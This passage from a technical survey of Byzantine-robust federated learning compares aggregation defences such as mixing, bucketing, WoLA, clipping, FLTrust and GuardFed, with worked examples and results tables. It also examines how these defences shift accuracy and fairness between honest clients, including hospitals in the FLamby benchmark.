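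In an earlier example, four of ten honest clients sent +1 for a rare word and six sent 0, so the mean was 0.4 but the median was 0. When the clients are grouped into random pairs, the median of the five bucket averages is 0.5 in 95% of rounds and 0 in the rest. The model then usually learns about the word, though 0.5 slightly overshoots the mean of 0.4.

Bucketing needs hardly any extra computation, but one attacker contaminates a whole bucket. With 20 clients in pairs, five attackers land in five different buckets in 52% of rounds. Half of the ten buckets are then contaminated, and a median or trimmed mean has no guarantee once half its inputs are bad. Wang and colleagues point out that pairing therefore halves the worst-case breakdown point, from 50% to 25%. Larger buckets smooth out differences between honest clients more but tolerate even fewer attackers.

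### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, avoid random groups. Their method, nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), has three steps:

1. For each update, the server finds the *n* − *f* closest updates, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with their average.
3. It applies a robust rule to the *n* mixed updates.

The honest values from the earlier aggregation example were 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.2, with a mean of 1.17. If a seventh client sends −20 and *f* = 1, mixing replaces each honest value with that mean and the attacker's value with −2.53. The trimmed mean then returns the honest mean of 1.17, compared with 0.96 without mixing.

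Mixing makes the result worse when the attacker sends 0.7 instead. For every client except the one that sent 2.2, the six nearest values now include 0.7 and exclude 2.2, so six of the seven mixed values are 0.92. Mixing lowers the trimmed mean from 0.96 to 0.92 and the median from 1.00 to 0.92, while plain averaging gives 1.10. An attacker whose value is closer to the majority than an unusual honest client's can therefore use mixing to exclude that client's value from the other clients' mixed values.

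The guarantee is weaker than the experiments. If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing gives it a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

Wang and colleagues note that this bound improves on κ only if the Byzantine share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is about 6% for κ = 1 and never exceeds about 11%. The bound is still useful when attackers are rare, because it shrinks as *f*/*n* falls, whereas the coefficients of Krum, the median and the geometric median don't.

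The server must compare every pair of updates, so the computation grows with *n*²*d*, as it does for Krum. This is easy with 17 clients, but Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, consider it too computationally demanding for large-scale training. The server must also choose *f* and see individual updates, which complicates encryption.

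### Accuracy with and without mixing

The most detailed comparison in *Fixing by Mixing* dates from 2023 and uses MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues drew each client's mix of digits from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to simulate differing data. Its parameter α controls how different the clients are, and α = 0.1 leaves most clients with only a few digits. These are the lowest accuracies over five attacks, averaged over five seeds:

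| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

All honest clients used momentum with β = 0.9, so momentum alone wasn't enough. Theory doesn't explain why the trimmed mean improved by more than 50 points, since its coefficient already has the best possible order without mixing. Allouah and colleagues suspect that explaining the improvement would require an average-case analysis.

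Even the best result is 19 points below the 98.0% that plain averaging reached without attackers. The table reports each run's highest accuracy, so it doesn't show any later decline. It also omits results for plain averaging under attack and for the robust rules without attackers, so readers can't work out how much accuracy the defence saves during an attack or how much mixing loses when there is none.

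Mixing did worse than an alternative against some attacks. Under A Little Is Enough (ALIE), in which attackers shift their updates by an amount similar to the spread of honest updates, the geometric median scored 92.0% alone and 81.3% after mixing. Under sign flipping, the same rule scored 91.3% after bucketing and 86.3% after mixing. An operator who expects only one of these attacks might therefore reject mixing, but its worst result was far better than the alternatives'.

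The gains also depend on how much the data differ. On CIFAR-10, with two of 17 clients running the ALIE attack, every rule with mixing did much better at α = 10, where clients are fairly similar, than at α = 1. Bucketing with the median stayed near 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, at both settings. Label flipping did much less damage, and at α = 10 the rules with mixing learned almost as fast under it as plain averaging did without attackers.

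### Making honest clients agree before they send anything

Erbani and colleagues change what honest clients compute. Their method, WoLA, deals with label skew, in which clients hold different proportions of each class but examples of a given class look alike everywhere. If client *i* has a share $p_i^c$ of class *c*, and $\mu^c$ is the average gradient for that class, then

$$g_i \approx \sum_c p_i^c\,\mu^c .$$

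The clients' gradients differ because their class shares differ. The server announces a common target distribution *q* once before training, and each client multiplies the loss of each class-*c* example by $q^c/p_i^c$ so that its gradient approximates $\sum_c q^c\mu^c$.

Suppose the average gradient for one parameter is +2 on cats and −1 on dogs. A client whose data is 90% cats has a gradient of 1.7, and one whose data is 90% dogs has a gradient of −0.7. If both weight their data so that cats and dogs count equally, both get 0.5, and an attacker who sends −0.7 no longer looks like an honest client with mostly dogs.

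The weighting adds almost no computation and doesn't require *f*, but it does add noise. If the first client has 100 images, its ten dog images together now count as much as its 90 cat images. If every image is equally noisy, the variance of the client's gradient rises to 2.8 times the unweighted value, so momentum would be a natural addition. Weighting can't make up for a class that a client doesn't have, so it doesn't help when each client holds a single class. It also doesn't correct other differences, such as handwriting style.

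The server also needs a sensible target. It can use prior knowledge or ask clients for their label proportions, but asking reveals something about their data and lets attackers lie. Erbani and colleagues argue that such lies have limited influence. They report that WoLA clearly outperforms existing methods across several models, datasets and attacks, and that bucketing and mixing perform much worse when a large share of clients are attackers. They also criticise FoundationFL, which adds copies of one client's update, for treating extreme values as malicious, which is unreliable when honest clients' data differ.

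### Cutting off distant updates completely

Centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the result, but a distant attacker still pulls as hard as the limit allows. Wang and colleagues show that this produces a lasting error that grows with both the share of attackers and the differences between honest clients. Their truncated-quadratic rule ignores distant updates completely:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n\sum_{i:\,\lVert u_i-v\rVert\le\tau}(u_i-v).$$

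The server repeats this step from each new *v*. In the theory, τ² equals (1 − δ)/δ times the sum of the variance among honest clients and the squared distance from *v* to the honest mean, where δ is the share of clients that are Byzantine. The server knows neither the variance nor the distance, so it has to estimate the threshold τ.

Suppose 20% of clients are Byzantine, the honest updates have standard deviation σ, and *v* starts at the honest mean. The threshold τ is then 2σ. If all honest updates lie within τ of *v* and the attackers all send the same very distant vector, centred clipping moves 0.4σ away from the honest mean in one step, while the truncated rule doesn't move. But if the attackers send a vector only 1.9σ away, both rules accept it in full and move by 0.38σ. Wang and colleagues give an example in which truncation removes the error entirely, but this works only if the attackers'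 updates lie beyond τ.

The threshold also determines how many unusual honest clients the rule ignores. It is 4.4σ when 5% of clients are Byzantine and 1.1σ when 45% are. If *v* is at the honest mean, at most *f* honest updates can lie beyond the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that the rule stayed robust even when the operator planned for about half of the clients to be Byzantine. This helps when *f* is unknown, but such a tight threshold can discard many honest updates in a round without attackers. In their tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the rule was more robust than its competitors in most cases.

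### Fixing the length of the server's step

In the normalised-momentum method from *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026), clients send momentum and the server combines it with a robust rule, optionally after mixing. The server then adds one operation, rescaling the result to a length of 1 before multiplying it by the step size. An attacker can therefore change the step's direction but not its length. Fixing the length is useful for models whose gradients change fastest where they are already large, a pattern researchers have observed in neural networks.

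The method guarantees that the smallest expected gradient length over *K* rounds is at most a term proportional to $K^{-1/4}$ plus 4κζ. ζ² limits the honest variance, as *G*² does when *B* = 0, and κ is a robustness coefficient for unsquared distances, so its values aren't comparable with those given earlier. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many rounds. The second term doesn't shrink with more training, and it is zero only if honest clients have identical gradients or κ is zero. Bolatov and colleagues call the second term a fundamental limit, but their theorem proves only an upper bound on the error.

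When the model is close to a good one, the honest clients' gradients almost cancel, so even a small malicious contribution can determine the direction of the update. Normalisation then scales that update up to a full step. The step size therefore has to shrink as training goes on.

Bolatov and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 20 clients, three of them Byzantine. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them up, so the clients' data differed greatly, and trained for 1,500 rounds. They compared the method with ordinary momentum at a constant step size and at a shrinking one, tuning the learning rate for each. The comparison with shrinking steps separates the benefit of normalising from that of smaller steps. They also trained a small language model that predicts text one character at a time. They report that normalised momentum was more robust than momentum without normalisation,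 which is encouraging but only weak evidence for models with billions of parameters.

### When plain averaging is the better defence

All these methods try to stop a robust rule from throwing away unusual honest data. But Peng, Li and Ling showed in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) that plain averaging can beat robust rules when attackers only change labels and honest clients' data differ strongly.

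The result depends on a limit on the attacker: every poisoned gradient must lie within some distance *A* of the honest mean. With a share δ of poisoned clients, the plain average is

$$(1-\delta)\,\bar g + \delta\,\bar g_{\text{poisoned}},$$

so its distance from the honest mean $\bar g$ is at most δ*A*. With 10% of clients poisoned, the error is at most a tenth of *A*. The differences between honest clients don't enter the bound directly, because plain averaging never discards an honest update.

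In simple models, label poisoning can change gradients only by a limited amount. In a standard linear classifier with softmax outputs, changing the label of an input *x* changes that example's gradient by exactly √2 times the length of *x*, whichever wrong label the attacker chooses. When honest clients hold different classes, their gradients differ by similar amounts, so a poisoned client's gradient is no more extreme than an honest client's.

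In the opening example, a robust rule loses accuracy when the unusual clients are honest. If the two clients that sent 1 are honest and two of the 18 that sent 0 are poisoned, the honest clients' average is 0.11. Any rule with a finite robustness coefficient for *f* = 2 must still return exactly 0, because the 18 identical values could all be honest, so it is wrong by 0.11. Plain averaging returns 0.10 and is wrong by only 0.01. If the two clients that sent 1 are the poisoned ones, the robust rule has no error and plain averaging is wrong by 0.10. Plain averaging therefore has a slightly smaller worst-case error over the two cases.

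Many robust rules discard more than this example requires. In the MNIST comparison with 17 clients, label flipping reduced accuracy to 12.8% with Krum, 33.3% with the median and 36.9% with the trimmed mean. Mixing raised all three above 93%, so the updates still contained plenty of useful information despite the attack. In Fang and colleagues' label-flipping test on Fashion-MNIST, plain averaging had a lower error than the median and trimmed mean, which also suggests that robust rules can discard useful information.

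The result doesn't carry over to attackers who can send any update, because *A* and the error of the plain average then have no limit. Even a data poisoner can increase *A* by supplying unusually large inputs, or so much data that the client takes thousands of local steps. The proof that plain averaging works therefore depends on the controls on inputs, dataset size and client software.

Norm bounding caps how far each attacker can move the average, so the operator can enforce a limit they would otherwise have to assume. It never discards a whole update, so it keeps much of plain averaging's advantage when clients' data differ.

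### Estimating heterogeneity before choosing a remedy

An operator can estimate *G* and *B* from a training run without attackers, using trusted clients or a simulation with a realistic division of data. At several points in the run, each client computes a gradient on all its data, and the operator records the squared length of the mean gradient and the variance around it. Suppose the results, which are invented, are:

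| Stage | Squared mean gradient | Variance between clients |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Late | 0.1 | 1.2 |

For any chosen *B*², the smallest possible *G*² is the largest value reached by the variance minus *B*² times the squared mean gradient. This is 9 when *B*² = 0 and 1 when *B*² = 2. The operator tries many values of *B*² and keeps the pair that gives the smallest error floor for the planned *n* and *f*. With 20 clients and *f* = 2, raising *B*² from 0 to 2 reduces the floor's main factor, *fG*²/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*), from 1.13 to 0.17. It also sets the breakdown point at 25%, so the guarantee would not cover five attackers.

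Allouah and colleagues used a similar search in *Robust Distributed Learning*, but measured gradients at 101 points on a straight line between the trained model and one with every parameter set to 10,000. Points from an actual training run are more relevant to an operator. The definition requires checking every possible model, which neither method does, so the estimates are useful as a guide but aren't guaranteed to hold.

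Repeating the measurement at two small batch sizes shows how much of the variation is noise. If the variance is 5.0 with batches of 32 and 3.5 with batches of 64, doubling the batch removes 1.5. Doubling halves the noise variance, so noise accounts for 3.0 of the original 5.0, and real differences between clients account for the other 2.0. Momentum with β = 0.9 would cut the noise to about 0.16 but would not reduce the 2.0. Mixing is worth testing to reduce those differences, or weighting if the clients' label counts explain them.

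The measurements shouldn't come from untrusted clients. An attacker could report extreme gradients to make honest clients seem more varied than they are, which might persuade the operator to loosen a threshold. If no trusted clients are available, the operator can simulate several levels of heterogeneity with the library by González and colleagues, which includes bucketing and mixing and plots accuracy against the number of attackers and the degree of heterogeneity. Their example tests a trimmed mean with clipping and mixing on ten honest clients with very different data and two attackers. The defence did well against an optimised version of ALIE but poorly against two other attacks, so testing against one attack isn't enough to choose a remedy.

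## Finding out which honest clients lose accuracy

When a defence lowers average accuracy by a few points, one client may bear nearly all of the loss. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) gives a small example in which six honest clients train a model of a simple logical function, and only one client has examples of a particular input. With plain averaging, the model is 100% accurate for every client. Krum and the trimmed mean, each configured for one attacker, both discard the unusual client's contribution. Average accuracy then falls to 92%, because the unusual client's accuracy drops to 50% while the other five stay at 100%.

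Rance and Svoboda call this an extreme case. On real census records, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data grew by only about half a point with Krum and two points with the trimmed mean. Average accuracy is still a poor indicator of such gaps. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) reports from a brief set of experiments that fairness can deteriorate much faster than accuracy as clients' data diverge.

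### Why the most distant client loses influence

Krum, the median and the geometric median all return a result close to where most updates lie. A client with unusual data sends updates far from the majority in nearly every round, so the same client repeatedly loses influence.

In 2022, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, who proposed bucketing, tested this on MNIST with 20 honest clients and no attackers. They made each digit rarer than the one before and gave clients different digits. Models trained with Krum, the median or the geometric median all scored below 90% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for plain averaging, because they learned only the two or three most common digits. When every client had a similar mix of digits, the same rules came within about one percentage point of plain averaging.

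An attacker can create the same imbalance with the mimic attack, in which every malicious client copies the same honest client's update in every round. Suppose five honest clients send +1 for a parameter and five send −1, so the honest mean is 0. If two malicious clients copy a client that sends +1, the median becomes +1, while the plain average moves only to 0.17. The server can't reject the copies as unusual without also rejecting the honest original.

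Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the images by digit before dividing them up, then ran this attack with five malicious clients among 25. The table also gives the results of the test without attackers.

| Rule | No attackers, some digits rare | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, after bucketing in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
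| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The copied client supplies six of the 25 updates, so it makes up 24% of the plain average instead of the 5% it would have among 20 honest clients. Plain averaging can tolerate this because it still uses everyone else's updates. Centred clipping does nearly as well for the same reason.

### A test on real hospitals

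Most experiments on robust rules divide a standard dataset among dozens of simulated clients. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used medical data that real institutions had collected separately, taken from a benchmark called FLamby. The study is a single-author preprint from late 2026 and covers three datasets:

| Dataset | Clients | Largest share of training data | Smallest share | Model |
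|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% | Switzerland, 6.2% (30 patients) | Logistic regression |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | US Northeast, 28.6% | Canada, 4.6% (40 patients) | Linear survival model |
| Skin images | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53.4% | Centre 5, 1.9% (351 images) | Linear classifier on a pretrained network's features |

The heart model's score is ordinary accuracy. The survival model's score is the C-index, the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order. The skin image model's score is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each type of lesion so that rare types count as much as common ones.

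Malkani first checked that the code reproduced FLamby's published results for plain averaging, and chose the settings on validation data before starting the main runs. There were 54,214 training runs, with 20 seeds for most settings. Each client took a turn as the attacker. In runs without an attack, the server was still set to defend against one or two attackers, so those runs measure how much accuracy the defence loses when no one attacks. Each score is an average over the last three evaluations, so a late collapse would lower it.

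### Krum and Bulyan need more hospitals

Some aggregation rules' guarantees require more clients than a small group has. Krum needs five clients to tolerate one attacker and seven to tolerate two, while Bulyan needs seven to tolerate one. A group of four hospitals therefore can't rely on either guarantee, and a group of six centres can't rely on Bulyan's.

With four hospitals, one of them an attacker, each Krum score counts only the nearest update, because *n* − *f* − 2 = 1. If the attacker copies another hospital's update, both copies score zero, so Krum always adopts that hospital's update.

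The trimmed mean becomes the median in the same group. Bucketing doesn't help much either, because six clients in pairs make only three buckets, and one attacker contaminates one of them.

Malkani also applies Krum's condition to Multi-Krum, where it is stricter than necessary. Bareilles and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of Multi-Krum that counts one more neighbour, as long as fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. But for four clients and one attacker the guarantee is weak, because their bound allows a squared error of almost six times the honest variance.

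### Who loses when nobody attacks

These are the skin-image results when all six centres are honest and the server plans for one attacker. "Weighted" means the rule weights each centre by its number of images.

| Rule | Unweighted: all images | Unweighted: worst centre | Weighted: all images | Weighted: worst centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.6% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Centred clipping | 49.4% | 43.5% | 54.6% | 48.8% |
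| Multi-Krum | 48.0% | 36.8% | 52.7% | 39.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 39.5% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| Median | 44.3% | 37.1% | 48.9% | 33.5% |
| Geometric median | 44.2% | 37.8% | 49.0% | 33.6% |
| Krum | 23.2% | 17.7% | Ignores weights | Ignores weights |

Without an attack, unweighted Multi-Krum lowers overall accuracy by only 1.6 points compared with plain averaging, but the worst-served centre scores seven points lower. Multi-Krum gave no influence to centre 3, which holds almost a tenth of the images.

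Even the largest centre can lose influence. Under the unweighted median, centre 0 had about half of an equal share of the influence, although it holds more than half of the images. The smallest centre had more than one and a half times an equal share. With the geometric median, accuracy on the smallest centre's images rose from 76.6% to 91.3%, while accuracy over all images fell by more than five points.

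In the heart data, the smallest hospital, Switzerland, sent the updates furthest from the others and lost the most influence. In the breast cancer data, Krum adopted Canada's update in roughly three out of four rounds and reached a C-index of 69.0, against 82.0 for plain averaging. Across the three datasets, the distance of a client's updates from the others predicted its loss of influence under the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping, but the client's size did not.

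Malkani recommends unweighted centred clipping, partly because it loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack. The size of that loss depends on the baseline. On skin images, centred clipping loses 0.2 points compared with unweighted averaging and 5.4 points compared with weighted averaging, the usual form of federated averaging. Most of the larger loss comes from giving up the weights.

Weighting can also lower some clients' accuracy. In the heart data, it raised overall accuracy from 70.9% under plain averaging to 74.3%, but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%. The worst-served hospital in the weighted run had only 45 test patients, which gives a standard error of about seven points. Malkani's intervals are much narrower because they describe variation between seeds, not between patients. They can therefore support a comparison on these 45 patients, but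 are little guide to accuracy on the hospital's future patients.

### Separating lost data from attack damage

When a large hospital attacks, the model loses that hospital's honest data as well as receiving harmful updates.

Malkani separates the two effects with a third run, the leave-out control, in which the hospital is absent and nobody attacks. The absent hospital still draws its random numbers, so every other hospital trains on exactly the same batches as in the other two runs. The change in accuracy is then

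$$\underbrace{A_{\text{attacked}}-A_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{total change}}=\underbrace{A_{\text{left out}}-A_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{lost data}}+\underbrace{A_{\text{attacked}}-A_{\text{left out}}}_{\text{attack damage}} .$$

For skin images, the unweighted median scores 44.3% without an attack. Leaving out centre 0 lowers the score by 7.5 points, and having it attack instead lowers the score by another 3.8, to about 33%. Two-thirds of the total 11.3-point loss therefore comes from the missing data, but someone who compared only the clean and attacked runs might blame the median for all of it.

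Plain averaging loses 10.6 points of accuracy to missing data and 8.5 to the attack, which leaves 30.5%. Compared with plain averaging, the median is 2.5 points more accurate under attack and 5.3 points less accurate without one. Centred clipping reaches about 36% under attack, which is 5.6 points above plain averaging, and is 0.2 points less accurate when there is no attack.

The part of the accuracy loss attributed to missing data also depends on the aggregation rule, though Malkani describes it as unavoidable. When Cleveland is absent from the heart data, plain averaging loses 8.2 points and the median loses 19.1. Both runs use the same three remaining hospitals, so the extra 10.9 points come from how the median combines them. An operator should compare leave-out scores between rules before concluding that a defence worked and that missing data caused the whole loss.

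The damage figures are averages over several simple attacks. They exclude ALIE, which hides malicious updates within the normal variation among honest ones. Malkani's version of ALIE builds the malicious update from the attacker's own honest update, so it puts back some of the missing data and can distort the split by up to 24.9 points.

With four or six clients and one attacker, the standard ALIE formula gives a shift of zero, so the attacker sends the mean update and does no harm. Malkani therefore added a version that shifts each parameter by one standard deviation. In the heart data, this version did the least harm to average accuracy of any attack, but it lowered the worst honest hospital's accuracy by 9.5 points under the median, compared with 0.3 under plain averaging.

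### When one client holds more than half the data

A weighted median sorts the clients' values for a parameter, adds up their shares of the data in that order until the total reaches half, and returns the value at that point. Centre 0 has 53.4% of the images, so the result is always the value it sends, whatever the other five centres send. If centre 0 sends 0.2 and the others send 1.0, the result is 0.2. If centre 0 sends −50, the result is −50.

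The weighted geometric median has the same weakness, because centre 0 pulls the median towards itself with a strength of 0.534 and the combined pull of the other centres is at most 0.466. Weighted centred clipping limits each step, but its estimate still drifts towards the attacker for the same reason.

Centre 0's control is harmful even when centre 0 is honest. Accuracy on centre 1's images was 43.1% under the weighted median and 74.3% under weighted averaging. Centre 1 has 17% of the training images, but they had no influence on the weighted-median model. If the five smaller centres left the group, they would lose less than a percentage point of accuracy on their own images.

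The next table gives the results when centre 0 attacks. The remaining accuracy is the clean score minus the losses from missing data and the attack.

| Rule | Attack damage, unweighted | Attack damage, weighted | Accuracy left, unweighted | Accuracy left, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.5 | 17.6 | 30.5% | 21.3% |
| Median | 3.8 | 25.1 | 33.0% | 12.4% |
| Geometric median | 3.3 | 19.5 | 33.2% | 14.9% |
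| Centred clipping | 2.9 | 16.1 | 36.1% | 22.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.3 | 3.0 | 35.1% | 33.7% |
| Multi-Krum | −2.0 | 1.7 | 36.5% | 33.5% |

The weighted median's accuracy falls to near random guessing. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum remain accurate because they decide what to drop by counting clients, and apply the weights only to what is left. An extreme value from centre 0 is then as easy to remove as one from centre 5. Multi-Krum's negative damage means that its accuracy was higher under attack than with centre 0 absent, because rejecting centre 0 let it include centre 3. A malicious centre 0 that stays just inside the honest range keeps its large weight, but the table doesn't cover that case because it leaves out ALIE.

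Weighting can be the better choice if the operator has good reason to trust the largest client. When two of the smaller skin-image centres attacked, weighted centred clipping lost 1.8 points and the unweighted version lost 6.2. Compared with weighted averaging, unweighted centred clipping scores 5.4 points lower when nobody attacks and 14.8 points higher when centre 0 attacks. If centre 0 is the only possible attacker, unweighted centred clipping therefore has the higher expected score when the probability of an attack is above 5.4/(5.4 + 14.8), or about 27%.

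A client's share of the data can also rise above half during training. No heart hospital holds half the data, but if Cleveland drops out, Hungary's share rises to 59.9%. Two colluding clients need only hold half between them. *Federated Learning* (2021), a survey from a signal-processing perspective, warns that a client can also lie about its size. Centre 5 has 351 images, but it would control the weighted median if it claimed slightly more than the 18,246 that the other five centres hold together. Malkani assumes that all clients report their sizes truthfully.

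Weighting clients by the amount of data they hold increases an attacker's influence, even when the attacker holds well below half of the data. The Northeast region holds 28.6% of the breast cancer data, and its attack did 6.9 points of damage with the unweighted geometric median and 14.5 with the weighted one.

The theory in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) also requires attackers to hold only a small share of both the clients and the data. Its method sets a stricter threshold for clients with more data, because more data should bring an honest update closer to the others. That holds for differences caused by random noise, but in Malkani's skin and breast cancer data, larger institutions tended to send the more distant updates. A stricter threshold for them could discard useful information.

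Several of these findings don't depend on Malkani. Karimireddy and colleagues had already shown that the median and Krum can ignore honest clients with unusual data, and that centred clipping largely avoids this. The halfway rule for the weighted median follows from arithmetic. But Malkani's preprint is the only source for the size of the damage to hospital models, the split between lost data and attack damage, and the observation that large institutions can be the ones discounted. It tests only linear models. Malkani also ran full training of the image network twice, as a check on the code, and it reached 61.5% on skin images. Larger models may respond differently.

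### Gaps between groups of people

Accuracy can also differ between groups of people whose data are spread over many clients. Malkani cites a 2023 workshop paper by Touat and Bouchenak, *Towards Robust and Bias-Free Federated Learning*, which reports unfairness between demographic groups under robust aggregation on tabular data.

*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured such gaps under attack. In COMPAS, one of its datasets, the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the paper compared African-American defendants with everyone else. Its main measure is the difference between the groups in how often the model correctly identifies a positive case. When 20% of clients attacked accuracy and clients' data differed, the median's accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 65.4%, while plain averaging's fell to 53.3%. But the median's gap between the groups grew from 19.4 to 26.2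 percentage points.

Those numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Li and colleagues report one value per setting and no measure of spread. Under median aggregation, an attack meant to widen the gap narrowed it to 13.9 points. They call their data split highly uneven, but its Dirichlet parameter is 5, so it is far more even than the split in Allouah and colleagues' MNIST comparison, where the parameter is 0.1.

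Li and colleagues' defence, GuardFed, gives each client a trust score:

$$\text{trust}_i = \max(0, \cos\theta_i)\; e^{-\tau\,\text{gap}_i} .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the client's update and one the server computes on its own data, $\text{gap}_i$ is the gap between groups in the client's model, and τ sets how heavily the score penalises that gap. The server averages the updates of clients whose score exceeds a threshold. Under the same attack on COMPAS, GuardFed reached 65.6% accuracy with a gap of 5.5 points. In a test on Adult, an income dataset, setting τ to 50 made the model fail completely under an attack on both accuracy and fairness.

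GuardFed needs clean records on the server that include the sensitive attribute. Li and colleagues gave it 1% of the training data and added synthetic records equal to another 4%. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that many federated systems have no data on sensitive attributes. Their operators could measure differences between clients, but not the gap between groups defined by such an attribute.

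A server that measures fairness can catch attacks that distance-based rules miss. *Fairis* (2026) describes attackers who keep accuracy close to normal and harm only fairness, so their updates look ordinary. But judging each update by its immediate effect on fairness can also exclude honest clients. Rance and Svoboda tried this in another six-client example without attackers, and the client with unusual data had 75% accuracy while the rest stayed at 100%. Its update made the model less fair in the short term, though it would have helped eventually.

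### Boosting or personalising the model for clients who lose

Some training methods try to help poorly served clients by enlarging their updates. In *q*-fair learning, a client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power *q*. At *q* = 1, a client with a loss of 2.0 multiplies its update by four times as much as a client with a loss of 0.5. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the server then can't use size alone to distinguish a struggling client's large update from an attacker's. Norm bounding would shorten both, which cancels much of the help. *FUSE* uses a small trusted dataset to tell them apart.

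Personalisation leaves the shared model as it is and gives each client its own version. A common approach is for client *i* to choose parameters *v* that minimise

$$F_i(v)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v-w\rVert^2 ,$$

where $F_i$ is the loss on the client's own data, *w* is the shared model and λ sets how closely the personal model must follow it. At λ = 0 the client trains alone. As λ grows, its model approaches the shared one.

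Suppose the best value of one parameter for the nurse in the keyboard example is −1, its value in the shared model is 0.8, and her loss is ½(*v* + 1)². Her personal value is then (−1 + 0.8λ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.5 it is −0.4, so her keyboard leans towards "ward" even though the shared model leans towards "match". She gets this benefit even if the server never decides whether her update was honest.

Personalisation still needs a sound shared model. If an attack pushes the shared value to −5, a football fan whose best value is +1 gets −1 at λ = 0.5, which is wrong for him. He could test several values of λ on his own data and choose one near zero, but then he would be training almost entirely on his own data. A large hospital might manage that, but the Swiss hospital, with 30 training patients, stands to lose much more accuracy.

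Malkani's leave-out runs give some idea of how much clients depend on taking part. When the other clients trained without Hungary, accuracy on Hungary's patients fell by up to 34.4 points. This overstates what Hungary would lose by leaving, because it could train its own model, an option Malkani didn't test.

Ditto (2021) is the best-known personalisation method for this purpose. Rance and Svoboda accept that personalisation can combine fairness with robustness but consider it a non-standard setup that doesn't solve the general problem. *FedAA* (2024), which learns how much weight to give each client, reports better accuracy and robustness than existing methods, including Ditto, with comparable fairness. It also selects clients to keep the shared model sound. An operator who adds personalisation should therefore still defend the shared model, and should compare each client's personal model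 with one trained only on that client's data.

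## Judging updates by trusted data, past behaviour or recomputation

Most aggregation rules only compare clients' updates with one another, so they fail once attackers are in the majority, and they tend to discard updates from honest clients with unusual data. A server can sometimes do better by checking each client's update against a small trusted dataset, the client's past updates, or its own recomputation of part of the client's work.

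### Scoring updates against a trusted one

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small clean dataset of its own, the root dataset. They used 100 examples in most tests, few enough for staff to collect and label by hand. Each round works like this:

1. The server trains the shared model on the root dataset, as a client would, and gets a reference update $u_0$.
2. It gives each client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the reference. The cosine is 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server replaces negative scores with 0.
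3. It rescales every update to the length of the reference.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

As a formula, the result is

$$F = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i, \qquad t_i=\max(0,\cos\theta_i).$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the reference update is (1, 0):

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
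|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (3, −4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Honest, with rare data | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Attacker | (−30, −40) | −0.6 | 0 | (−0.6, −0.8) |

The plain average is (−5.75, −9.75), but FLTrust returns (0.71, 0). It gives zero weight to the attacker and also to the honest client with rare data, whose update is perpendicular to the reference, not opposed to it.

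A subtler attacker could send (3, −4), the same update as the second honest client. Its trust score would be 0.6, and the result would move to (0.68, −0.24). One attacker can't push the result much further sideways than that, because an update that points further from the reference gets a lower score. FLTrust also keeps the result no longer than the reference, which limits the size of the damage.

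In 2020, Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. These are the errors on CIFAR-10:

| | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Label flipping | 21% | 27% | 18% |
| Attack designed for Krum | 24% | 52% | 18% |
| Attack designed for the trimmed mean | 81% | 72% | 20% |
| Attack designed for FLTrust | 90% | 69% | 20% |

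With no attack, FLTrust lowered accuracy by two points here and by at most one point in the other five tests. The model still learned mostly from the clients. On MNIST, training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Replacing negative scores with zero was essential. Without that step, the error on MNIST was 28% with no attack and 90% under several attacks.

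### When the trusted data are unlike the clients' data

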